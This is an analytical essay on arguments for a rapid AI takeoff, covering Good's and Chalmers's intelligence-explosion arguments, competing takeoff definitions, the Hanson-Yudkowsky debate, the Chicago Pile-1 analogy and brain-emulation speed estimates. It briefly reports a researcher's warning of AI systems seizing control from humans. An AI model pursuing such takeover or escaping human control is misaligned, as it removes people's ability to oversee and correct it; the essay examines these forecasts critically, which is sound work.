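# Arguments for a rapid AI takeoff and how far they rest on analogy

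## What is claimed when a rapid takeoff is predicted

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is rapid if it lasts between a few days and a few years. Researchers who expect a rapid takeoff usually cite recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would do the research that produces better AI systems, which would then do the next round. If each round speeds up the next, so that progress accelerates sharply, the result is called an intelligence explosion.

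The idea of a rapid takeoff is about sixty years old. For most of that time nobody had a machine to test it on, and its supporters relied on comparisons with simulated brains, the gap in ability between animals and humans, and past jumps in economic growth. Critics call these comparisons speculative, while supporters reply that the case has some basis. The dispute has become more pressing because AI systems now do a real share of the research at the companies that build them. Judging it requires knowing what supporters claim, and their claims differ.

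### Good's argument and Chalmers's reconstruction

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

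Good's conclusion follows mostly from his definition. A machine that beats people at everything also beats them at designing machines, so it can design a better machine than people can. If it was itself the best machine that people could build, it can design something better than itself. This reasoning doesn't depend on a guess about brains or hardware. But the definition does not establish whether anyone will build such a machine, or whether one improvement will lead to another. Good thought it "more probable than not" that one would be built within the twentieth century, which turned out wrong. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that Good's passage only implies the repetition, in which one AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on.

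Good came closest to giving a number when he answered the computing pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if someone could build that machine, then for double the cost it could probably be ultraintelligent. He was claiming that the gap between human level and well beyond it is narrow, but he offered no calculation to support this.

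The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument so that an opponent could see which premise to deny. In Chalmers's terms, AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

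1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their abilities, such as a war, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. Chalmers deliberately keeps the timing loose. He lets "before long" mean within centuries and "soon after" mean within decades, though he adds that "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps. Someone who accepts every premise therefore need only accept that superintelligence will follow within decades of human-level AI.

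For the step from AI to AI+, Chalmers relies on what he calls extendible methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Programs and learning algorithms nearly always have room for improvement. Brain emulation is a doubtful case, because copying a brain more faithfully does not make it more intelligent. Fast emulated brains might still help to find some other method.

The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's argument with the repetition made explicit. Each system creates a successor more intelligent than itself by at least a fixed margin, and enough of these margins add up to superintelligence. This requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument and defends it mainly by observing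 that someone like Turing could design much more than an average person.

The thesis could fail. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain in intelligence that yields a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5% in the one after, and so on. The generations would keep improving forever but never get more than about 21% above the starting point, which is far short of superintelligence.

Another worry is that "intelligence" may not be a single quantity. Chalmers replaces it with two abilities. The first, such as programming, can be used to build systems that have more of it, and the second is one that people care about and that increases with the first. The explosion then happens in programming, and it extends to medicine or military strategy only as far as those abilities improve along with programming. Chalmers leaves open how strong that connection is.

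### The step that the premises leave out

The proportionality thesis is consistent with widely different times to superintelligence. Suppose superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, a multiple Chalmers uses as an illustration, and each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last. Reaching that level takes 49 generations. At a constant rate of one generation a year, that is 49 years, and at a constant rate of one a week, it is 49 weeks. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all 49 take less than two years.

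They differ in generation time, the time one round of the loop takes. Good's premises don't specify it. Chalmers gets the "soon after" in the last premise by separately assuming that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than human brains. This assumption draws on an older argument, which Chalmers calls the speed explosion and distinguishes from the intelligence explosion. If computing speed doubles every two years of researchers' working time, and the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers, then the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, so the infinite series is complete within four years. Nobody expects this to happen literally, since physics imposes limits.

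In practice, faster thinking shortens only the time spent thinking in each round. If training a new model takes three months, a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster still waits three months, unless the extra thinking leads to a way to shorten the training. Ord therefore treats generation time as central, and shows that growth can head towards infinity at a finite date only if generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, although very fast growth is possible without that.

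So the unproven step is that each round of improvement will bring a large enough gain, quickly enough, to speed up the next. Good passes over this step with the word "unquestionably", while Chalmers puts part of it in his proportionality thesis and part in an assumption about hardware. News that recursive self-improvement "has begun" is therefore weaker evidence of a rapid takeoff than it seems. Ord uses the term broadly enough to cover cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out.

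### Height, speed and jumps

People who argue about takeoff often conflate three claims. One is that AI will end up far beyond humans. Chalmers's premises, which include the phrase "within decades", mostly support this claim. Someone could accept this claim and still expect the transition to take a century.

The claim about speed is that the transition to superintelligence will be quick. Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Reply* includes speed in the definition of a singularity, describing it as a "rapid increase" to superintelligence. This makes it easy to mistake an argument that AI will reach superintelligence for an argument that it will do so quickly.

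Another claim is that the passage will be discontinuous, meaning that it will include a jump well above the earlier trend. A takeoff can be rapid without such a jump. If AI ability had been doubling every six months for years, it would go from human level to sixteen times that level in two years without departing from the trend. A takeoff can also include a jump and still be slow overall. A new training method might produce four years of progress overnight, after which the old pace resumes and the rest of the takeoff takes decades. Some authors also use "discontinuity" to mean a break in human affairs, regardless of whether AI ability jumps above its trend. The philosopher David Thorstad does so in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, where the hypothesis he criticizes includes accelerated growth and a discontinuity in human history.

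When human-level AI will arrive is also a separate question. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would be a surprise, but he still thought that an intelligence explosion afterwards deserved to be taken very seriously.

### One future, several labels

People use "slow" and "fast" to mean different things. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to a summary by the forecasting project AI Impacts, a slow takeoff in his scheme takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Much of what people now call a rapid takeoff would be moderate for Bostrom.

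Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the standard technique for training chatbots on human ratings, proposed a test based on economic growth instead. In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), he called a takeoff slow if the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes more than 23 years, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be unlike anything in modern economic history.

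An invented example shows how far the two schemes can come apart. World output has been growing at 3% a year, and then this happens:

| Year | Growth in output | Output at year's end (start = 100) | AI compared with the best human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 120 | Worse, but useful in most trades |
| 2 | 20% | 144 | Worse, but useful in most trades |
| 3 | 20% | 173 | Worse, but useful in most trades |
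| 4 | 20% | 207 | Worse, but useful in most trades |
| 5 | 50% | 311 | Equal in January, far better by September |
| 6 | 120% | 684 | Far better |

Output doubles over the first four years, and the first one-year doubling comes only after that, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. The passage from human level to far beyond it takes eight months, which makes the takeoff moderate by Bostrom's definition and rapid in the ordinary sense. If that passage took four days and the output figures stayed the same, the takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's definition but still slow by Christiano's, which depends only on output.

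A takeoff can also be slow by Bostrom's definition and fast by Christiano's. Suppose AI takes 25 years to get from human level to far beyond it, but cost and regulation keep it out of most workplaces until the end of that period. Economic growth stays near 3%, and then output doubles within a year. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, an online essay, describes a broadly similar path, in which AI has no major effect on the economy until it is about to transform it.

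Christiano's test is about whether progress is gradual. Christiano thinks the disagreement is mostly about what happens before anyone builds very powerful AI, and expects weaker systems to have radically transformed the world by then. A takeoff that is "slow" in this sense could still come soon, be over quickly and be dangerous. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover (AI systems taking control from humans) within three years, and meaningful risk even within six to twelve months.

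### Who holds the claim now, and who doubts it

The most prominent recent statement is *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published on 28 September by a programme at the University of Cambridge. It argues that automating AI research could compress years of AI progress into months or less. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern neural-network research, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*).

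Their reasoning follows Good's but adds an estimate of how many researchers automation could supply. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today. A company can run many copies of an AI system that does research, so automation could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, who would help to build better successors. Dong Jing (2026), in an account for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, explains how the paper calculates the possible speedup. The calculation starts from returns to software research, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Estimates from three areas of AI research put this number at roughly 1.2 to 1.9, and above one the cycle of AI improving AI can accelerate without more computing power. If AI takes over the research completely and the returns stay in that range, progress could become ten times faster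 within about a year and a half.

This is a conditional claim about speed. It doesn't require a sudden jump, because the tenfold increase builds up over eighteen months. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that those making the claim call an explosion far from certain and name several things that could prevent it: limited computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns and slow training runs. The list of signatories is a good reason to take the question seriously, but the five-week figure still depends on the two assumptions.

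Other supporters use a similar name for a different claim. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade looks likely even on conservative assumptions. This claim is about technology in general, which could speed up tenfold whether or not AI research becomes self-accelerating.

Predictions of a rapid takeoff have many sceptics, including the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026), who made his case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* the day before Chan and colleagues published. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a disagreement over how to interpret the same facts. Some observers see the use of AI in AI research as the early stages of Good's loop. Others see it as a better tool for people to use,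 much as modern programming languages were an improvement on machine code.

Clearer definitions would remove part of this disagreement, but not all. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), found that people with similar training in the same organisations, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Some of the remaining disagreement is about the step that Good passed over. Tom Davidson (2026) makes this explicit in *Updates from METR report*, a response to an outside assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Davidson took the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but as only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Davidson's key question is whether the loop is strong enough to accelerate over time with computing power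 held fixed.

An argument for answering yes to Davidson's question can rest on an analogy, a model or a measurement. One analogy is with human evolution, in which humans far outran other apes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026), offers a model in which an explosion occurs in 49% of simulated runs. Anthropic reports a measurement of the share of its research work done by AI with only high-level supervision, which rose from 1% to 26% in five months of 2026. Each kind of support can fail for a different reason. The comparison with apes fails if whatever made the difference in human evolution has no counterpart in AI. A better measurement of AI progress would not repair it, and refuting it would not affect the simulation. Tadepalli's 49% will change once someone establishes how fast AI efficiency is improving, because that input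 accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result. The 26% may be accurate, but it is a share of work done rather than a rate of progress, so it does not answer Davidson's question or show that anything is accelerating.

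## How to test an argument by analogy

An argument by analogy reasons from a known case, the source case, to an unknown one, the target case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives its form roughly as follows:

1. The source case and the target case share certain features.
2. The source case has a further feature.
3. Therefore the target case has that feature too, or something similar.

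The conclusion of an argument by analogy isn't certain, and some arguments by analogy are much better than others. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that there might be life on other planets, because they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as Earth does, and several have moons, but nobody has found life there. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which until then only morphine had done. Its chemical structure also resembled morphine's, so he guessed that it would relieve pain, and it did.

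Reid listed more similarities than Schaumann, but he had no idea which of them, if any, had made Earth habitable, whereas Schaumann could reasonably suppose that a drug's structure causes its effects. In a review of a book on analogical arguments, Kenny Easwaran notes that analogies are much weaker than deductive or statistical arguments, and that people tend to use them where they don't understand a field well enough for anything stronger.

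### From the philosophers' criteria to five questions

Counting similarities and differences, as textbooks often advise, fails because most similarities are irrelevant. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions in 1966. The two cases must have observable similarities. In the source case, the shared features must be causally related to the feature that the argument projects onto the target. The target must also not be known to lack anything essential to that relation. For example, physicists once modelled heat as a fluid, but a flowing fluid is conserved and heat turned out not to be, so for Hesse the analogy was no longer acceptable.

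Each condition is a little too strict. Many good analogies in mathematics and physics rest only on shared equations, with no observable similarity. Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because lightning shared twelve other properties with laboratory electricity. He knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction to points, and added, "Let the experiment be made." Whether a difference is essential also depends on the conclusion. A box differs from a rectangle in many ways that don't matter if the question is which shape encloses the most.

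In *By Parallel Reasoning*, Bartha (2009) keeps only the core of Hesse's idea. A good analogy needs a clear connection in the source case between the shared features and the feature being inferred, and some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so someone might guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Bartha's method is to write out the proof for rectangles, list what it uses, and check whether any of that is missing in three dimensions.

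Five questions follow from this, and they apply to every analogy about AI takeoff:

1. **What should carry over?** The same comparison can support several conclusions, and a difference that ruins one may leave another untouched.
2. **What caused it in the source case?** This is Bartha's connection. If nobody knows the cause, the argument is at best in Franklin's position and needs an experiment.
3. **Is that cause present in AI?** A shared name or a general resemblance doesn't establish this.
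4. **What difference could cancel it?** The cause may be present along with something that works against it. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps they live on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but cold is bad for life, so the closer match gives the weaker argument.
5. **Does the analogy give a rate, a bound or only a possibility?** A bird shows that heavier-than-air flight is possible. Its weight is a bound, since a flying machine can evidently be at least that heavy. Neither gives the speed of an airliner.

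The last question matters because people use analogies for different purposes. Engineers can calculate the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water flowing through a model, because the same equations govern the flow and the stresses. Darwin, by contrast, thought that the analogy with animal breeding made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", enough to justify looking further.

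### A worked example: the first nuclear reactor

In a chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) compared self-improving AI with the first nuclear reactor. He argued that an AI might make a huge jump in intelligence after passing a threshold, as the reactor's activity did after passing its own.

Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite, under a stand at a Chicago sports ground and started it on 2 December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If it is below one, every chain of fissions dies out, and if it is above one, the reaction grows until something stops it.

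Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, put the pile's reproduction factor at about 1.0006 with all the neutron-absorbing cadmium strips removed. At 0.06% growth per round, the reaction takes about 1,156 rounds to double.

The length of those rounds is less certain. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes and rose about 16,000-fold. Fourteen doublings do give 16,384, but Fermi wrote that with the cadmium fully out the intensity doubled roughly every minute, and that the "relaxation time" was about two minutes. Physicists normally use that term for growth by a factor of 2.72, which would make the doubling time about 83 seconds. The U.S. government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, which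 drew on Fermi's account, explained it as the time to double, and this may be how the two-minute figure spread. The growth may also have been slower on the day because the last cadmium strip was not fully out. A doubling time of one to two minutes is safe to use.

At that rate each round took between a twentieth and a tenth of a second on average, which is very slow for a nuclear reaction. The rounds were slow because the reaction needed delayed neutrons to keep growing. Most neutrons come out at the moment of fission, but a small percentage emerge seconds later. Fermi credited these delayed neutrons with making the reaction easy to control by hand. If every round had taken a thousandth of a second, the same factor of 1.0006 would have doubled the reaction in about 1.2 seconds. If the factor had been only about 0.65% higher, the immediate neutrons could have sustained the reaction alone,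 and nobody could have moved a control rod in time.

Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, warns against a common confusion between two nuclear comparisons. The first is with nuclear weapons, which were an abrupt jump in technology, and by 1945 the best explosive was 4,500 times as potent as TNT. That jump came from moving to a much more concentrated natural source of energy, with no sources in between, and AI has no obvious equivalent. The second is with a single reactor pile, which went from nearly inert to self-sustaining after a small change.

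The reaction in the nuclear pile grew because each fission led, on average, to more than one other. AI progress would grow in a similar way if each improvement in AI led, through the research that AI does, to a larger one. The comparison shows that a process that feeds on its own output can have a threshold and behave very differently on either side of it. It also gives a physical example of why generation time matters, since being above the threshold doesn't determine how fast the process grows.

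The analogy with a nuclear chain reaction can't show whether AI research is above its threshold, because facts about uranium aren't evidence about AI research. Fermi's team used measurements rather than an analogy to find the threshold for their pile. They measured neutron activity as they added layers and plotted a ratio that would reach zero at the threshold. The plot indicated that this would happen at about the 56th layer, and they built 57. Between the 15th layer and the 54th, the activity at the centre rose nearly 300-fold, from 42 counts a minute to 12,400, while the pile was still below the threshold.

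That detail shows that rapid growth doesn't prove an explosion is under way. Stray neutrons kept starting new chains, and below the threshold each chain produced more neutrons before dying out. At a multiplication factor of 0.9, one stray neutron leads to ten in total, and at 0.99 to a hundred. In AI, human researchers and new computing power could play the same part as the stray neutrons. Progress might become ten times faster and still level off once companies stopped adding people and chips.

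The pile's factor stayed nearly constant while the pile ran, because the thousandth round of fissions was no harder than the first. But research problems may get harder as researchers solve the easy ones, so AI's factor could start above one and then fall below it, cancelling the effect. It could also rise if better AI systems found better ways to do research.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* responds to the objection that every growing process reaches a limit. It points out that the limit need not be low, which is correct but doesn't establish where the threshold is. According to the book's website, nobody can model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood chain reactions, and this is a reason for caution. That may well be right, but it also means that the reactor analogy shows only that a rapid takeoff is possible and can't be used to estimate its rate or its limit.

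### Hanson and Yudkowsky on method

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated AI takeoff on a blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

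Hanson attributed the gap to a difference in method. He applied standard tools to unusual topics, relying mostly on abstractions from the study of innovation and economic growth. An abstraction keeps some details of a thing and ignores the rest. A hammer's length and the mass of its head matter for working out how hard it hits, while its colour and texture matter for judging it as wall decoration. Hanson argued that a feature is useful or useless for a purpose, rather than deep or superficial in itself. Thousands of researchers had tested the growth economists' abstractions on real events, and he thought that, in those terms, the coming of machine intelligence resembled the arrival of humans, farming and industry.

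Hanson also cited the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s led a team that built tools to help it build better tools. In 1968 the team showed the public the first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. If a small group could ever pull far ahead by improving its own ability to improve, this one should have had a chance. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

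Yudkowsky found the comparison with Engelbart "flabbergasting". He thought the relevant difference was how directly a system's output feeds back into the system. He had set out his general objection in June 2008 in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*. A computer chip adds because its designer understood addition well enough to prove that the circuit would do it, not because its beads of solder look like the beads of an abacus. Someone who argues from resemblance without knowing how either thing works has no grounds for complaint when the resemblance fails.

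During the debate Yudkowsky distinguished three ways to forecast. The "strong inside view" calculates the result, which works when the parts of a problem are precisely predictable, as with a moon rocket. The "outside view" uses the results of earlier cases and ignores the details, which works when a case is much like many earlier ones. For something really new, he thought the best method was the "weak inside view", tracing the causes and drawing only loose conclusions, and only where the support strongly favors one side. His example was Moore's law, the long trend of steady growth in computing power. He argued that human engineers produced that trend, so if minds a million times faster replaced them, progress ought to speed up, whatever the past curve looked like.

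By his own account, he could use this method to predict that things should speed up, but not by a specific amount, such as a doubling time halving. He also couldn't think of a historical case in which the weak inside view and a simple extrapolation had clashed, so he had no track record to cite for the method. Hanson had more of a record to cite but was not very confident either. He gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that his series of past growth accelerations would not continue roughly as before.

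### Choosing a reference class

The outside view bases a forecast on a reference class, which is a set of past cases. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky wrote that it works best when the class is obvious and the new case is much like the past ones, as with student essays. Students who planned to finish an essay ten days early finished one day early, which was also when they said they usually finished.

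Self-improving AI has at least three candidate reference classes. One critic classed the intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have supposedly never come true. Hanson classed it with the great accelerations of growth, which suggested an economy that doubles within weeks. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis" and said that, if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the start of human design, and would conclude that people who expect business as usual are about to look foolish. He had already complained to Hanson in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Yudkowsky 2005) that people tend to pick such analogies after deciding what the answer ought to be.

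The complaint applies equally to Yudkowsky's class. Hanson replied that outside and inside views lie on a continuum, and suggested comparing the reliability, ambiguity and track record of the abstractions behind them. Yudkowsky wanted to drop the labels, list the underlying events and see how much we can learn about AI from them. The two proposals are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests, because both require a reason for grouping the cases. The best reason is a shared cause. If people can't agree on the cause, a forecaster should use several classes and accept a wider range of answers.

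### Who turned out to be right?

Hanson and Yudkowsky were both wrong about how AI would arrive. Hanson thought emulated brains would probably come first, and Yudkowsky favoured hand-coded AI, but today's leading systems are neural networks that companies train on data. Hanson has so far been more accurate about who would build them. Several large companies have comparable systems and build on one another's ideas, and no single machine has suddenly become far more capable than the rest.

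One later commenter on *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* wrote that its passage on neural networks "has aged poorly". In it, Yudkowsky mocked the hope that a network would think because it was parallel and interconnected like a brain, and compared this to building a computer in the shape of a little person and expecting it to walk. He can be partly defended on the ground that he was attacking a bad inference, which may still have a true conclusion. But he also wrote that nobody would succeed in designing AI without being able to explain, without referring to the brain, how the algorithm would produce intelligence. Engineers have since got a very long way without that explanation, so a loose resemblance was a better guide than he allowed, much as it was for Franklin.

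The central disagreement is harder to score. Suppose Hanson put the probability of the sudden jump at exactly 1% and Yudkowsky put it at exactly 10%. If the jump never happens, Hanson gave that outcome 99% and Yudkowsky gave it 90%, which favours Hanson by a factor of only 1.1. A jump would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of ten. Years without a jump are therefore weak evidence about who had the better estimate. Taken literally, the bet was also about a hand-coded AI, so the two sides could disagree about whether a jump by a trained network counts.

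### Should people stop using analogies?

In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett accepts that analogies can help to explain a concept, but he objects that people constantly mistake them for arguments, and often intend them as arguments. An analogy can then give the impression that a specific, credible model of AI lies behind it when none exists. Barnett wants people to depend on analogies much less, rather than replace the usual ones with better ones.

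Barnett also sees a double standard. Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, had rejected a comparison between AI and Google Maps because programmers decided what Google Maps should do and wrote the code for it, which is not how companies develop AI systems. Barnett agrees, but asks whether the popular comparison in which AI is to humans as humans are to chimpanzees is much better.

*Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, an online essay that cites Barnett's warning, is more favourable to analogies. No two things are alike in every way, so a list of differences doesn't refute an analogy. The two cases need only be similar in the ways that matter to the conclusion. This is right, but the person making the analogy still has to say which ways those are, and Barnett argues that they often don't.

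Another reply, from Hanson's side of the 2008 debate, is that people always make sense of new things with ideas they formed about old ones, so giving up explicit analogies may only hide them. An equation for AI progress that borrows its form from the economics of industrial research still assumes that the two are alike. But an equation has terms that someone can measure, and a bad assumption in it is easier to find.

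Barnett's criticism is strongest when nobody has identified the cause that the two cases are supposed to share. It is weaker against the reactor comparison, as long as people use that comparison only to explain thresholds and cycle times.

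## Testing the argument from brain simulation

Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a particular brain in fine detail and building a computer model that behaves as that brain does. Nobody has done this for a human, or even for a mouse. But the idea has long played a part in arguments for a rapid takeoff, because it seems to offer a route to human-level AI that doesn't depend on anyone working out how intelligence operates. The argument goes like this:

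1. A brain is a physical system, and its behaviour follows from the behaviour of its parts.
2. A computer could simulate those parts closely enough to reproduce the behaviour.
3. The owners of the simulation could run it faster than a brain, copy it and edit it.
4. A large, fast population of simulated researchers would speed up research, including research on better simulations and better AI.

### What emulation requires

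Chalmers uses emulation mainly to argue that there will be human-level AI. His premises are that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that an emulation would count as AI. The philosopher John Searle objected that an emulated brain might lack a mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by defining intelligence in terms of behaviour alone, since a system that produced superintelligent work would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

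*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that followed a workshop in Oxford, gives the fullest engineering case for brain simulation. Its central hypothesis is that engineers would need a database of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but not an understanding of how the brain produces thought.

Brain emulation works only if there is some level of detail below which smaller events stop mattering. Computers have such a level, so a programmer who emulates an old computer can track its bits and ignore the electric currents that carry them. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if brains are like turbulent fluids, which have no such level. Most of the workshop's participants guessed that brains do have one, somewhere between the firing of whole neurons and the chemistry inside them.

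Their hypothesis also makes the editing in step 3 less certain. Engineers who copy a brain without understanding it won't know how to improve it. They could change copies at random and keep whatever helped, but nobody knows how long that would take.

### How far emulation has come

The main recent survey is *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues. Its *Research Report* lists about 300 neurons for an adult roundworm, 140,000 for a fruit fly, 70 million for a mouse and 86 billion for a human.

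Researchers have complete wiring maps for the worm and the fly. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a map of the whole male fly brain, with a zebrafish brain and part of a mouse brain to follow. It described modelling the human brain as out of reach. Scientists have mapped part of the mouse visual cortex, as the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes.

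Emulating a brain takes more than a map of its wiring. One group used a fly map to simulate the entire fly brain, but according to *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation*, its neurons were simplified units that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold, and the simulated fly had no body. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* reports that fly models have so far reproduced the known dynamics of some circuits, and worm models have reproduced specific behaviours. The maps show which neurons connect but leave out the key proteins, which makes it hard to infer how each connection works.

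Cost is another obstacle. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and keep 20 electron microscopes busy for about five years. Checking the traced wiring by hand would cost another $7–21 billion, at least 23 times as much, so automating the checking would save far more than better microscopes would. Costs are falling quickly, from around $16,000 per neuron in 1986 and heading towards $1 by 2030, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025). Mapping a human brain would still cost $86 billion at $1 per neuron.

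In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power and money for scanning facilities to be the main constraints on brain emulation. The overview of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* instead names experimental data as the bottleneck, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Nobody has recorded the activity of any animal's whole brain neuron by neuron. Faithful models of animals with fewer than a million neurons may be possible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. A human brain has roughly a million times as many neurons as a fly's, so emulated human researchers are very unlikely to start a takeoff in the next few years.

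### A year of thought in 31 seconds

The best-known number in this argument compares the speed of neurons and computer chips. A fast neuron fires about 100 times a second. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, runs at 1.755 billion cycles a second, about 17.5 million times as fast. Supporters often use a rounder, more cautious figure of a million. A mind running a million times faster than a brain would live through a year in about 31 seconds and a century in less than an hour. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allows 1,000 transistor operations for each firing of a neuron and still gets a speed-up of 10,000, which would fit a year into about 53 minutes.

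The ratio of clock rates is a poor guide to the speed of a simulation, because all the neurons in a brain work at once. Sandberg and Bostrom put the number of connections between neurons at about 10¹⁵. According to a comment under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an H100 has roughly 560,000 multiplying units, so each would have to process many connections one after another.

The chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in total. Dividing Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates by that figure gives the number of chips that one emulated person would need:

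| What the model includes | Operations per second at normal speed | Chips at normal speed | Chips at a million times normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing of neurons and state of connections | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| Also electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² | 10 million | 10 trillion |
| Also chemical concentrations in each neuron | 10²⁵ | 10 billion | 10 quadrillion |

Even with enough memory, a single chip would run the simplest of these models a thousand times slower than a brain, although its clock is millions of times faster than any neuron. The estimates are rough, and purpose-built chips or better models could cut them by a large factor. The same comment describes a hypothetical machine with a separate multiplier for each of the 175 billion weights (adjustable numbers) in a language model. This machine would run one to two million times faster than a brain, but would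 need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100.

Hardware used to speed up a simulated brain can't also be used to run more copies of it. A billion chips could simulate one person at a million times normal speed or a million people at normal speed. Simulating the million people is easier to engineer, because a model that updates every thousandth of a second would have to update every billionth of a second after a millionfold speed-up, and light travels only 30 centimetres in that time. Signals also take time to cross a real brain, so some signals between chips could take longer than one update, but a billion chips would take up too much space for this allowance to be enough.

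Jacob Cannell suggests that the brain's slowness is probably efficient for its energy budget, because it lets the brain make full use of an enormous memory. A reply to *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* quotes this passage and counters that a superintelligence could simply build a brain the size of a factory. That answers a worry about whether fast minds are possible, but it leaves open how rapid a takeoff would be, because a factory takes time to build.

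Most of the large neural simulations that Sandberg and Bostrom reviewed in 2008 ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than biology. Sandberg and Bostrom attributed this to researchers' habit of choosing models big enough to fill their computers, and they expected even early emulations to run at close to normal speed.

Experiments delay research in the same way training runs do. To a researcher who thinks a million times faster than normal, a one-hour experiment would feel like 114 years. Such a researcher could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, but that doesn't show how fast research would move, even if careful planning made many experiments unnecessary.

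### What if the hardware is ready first?

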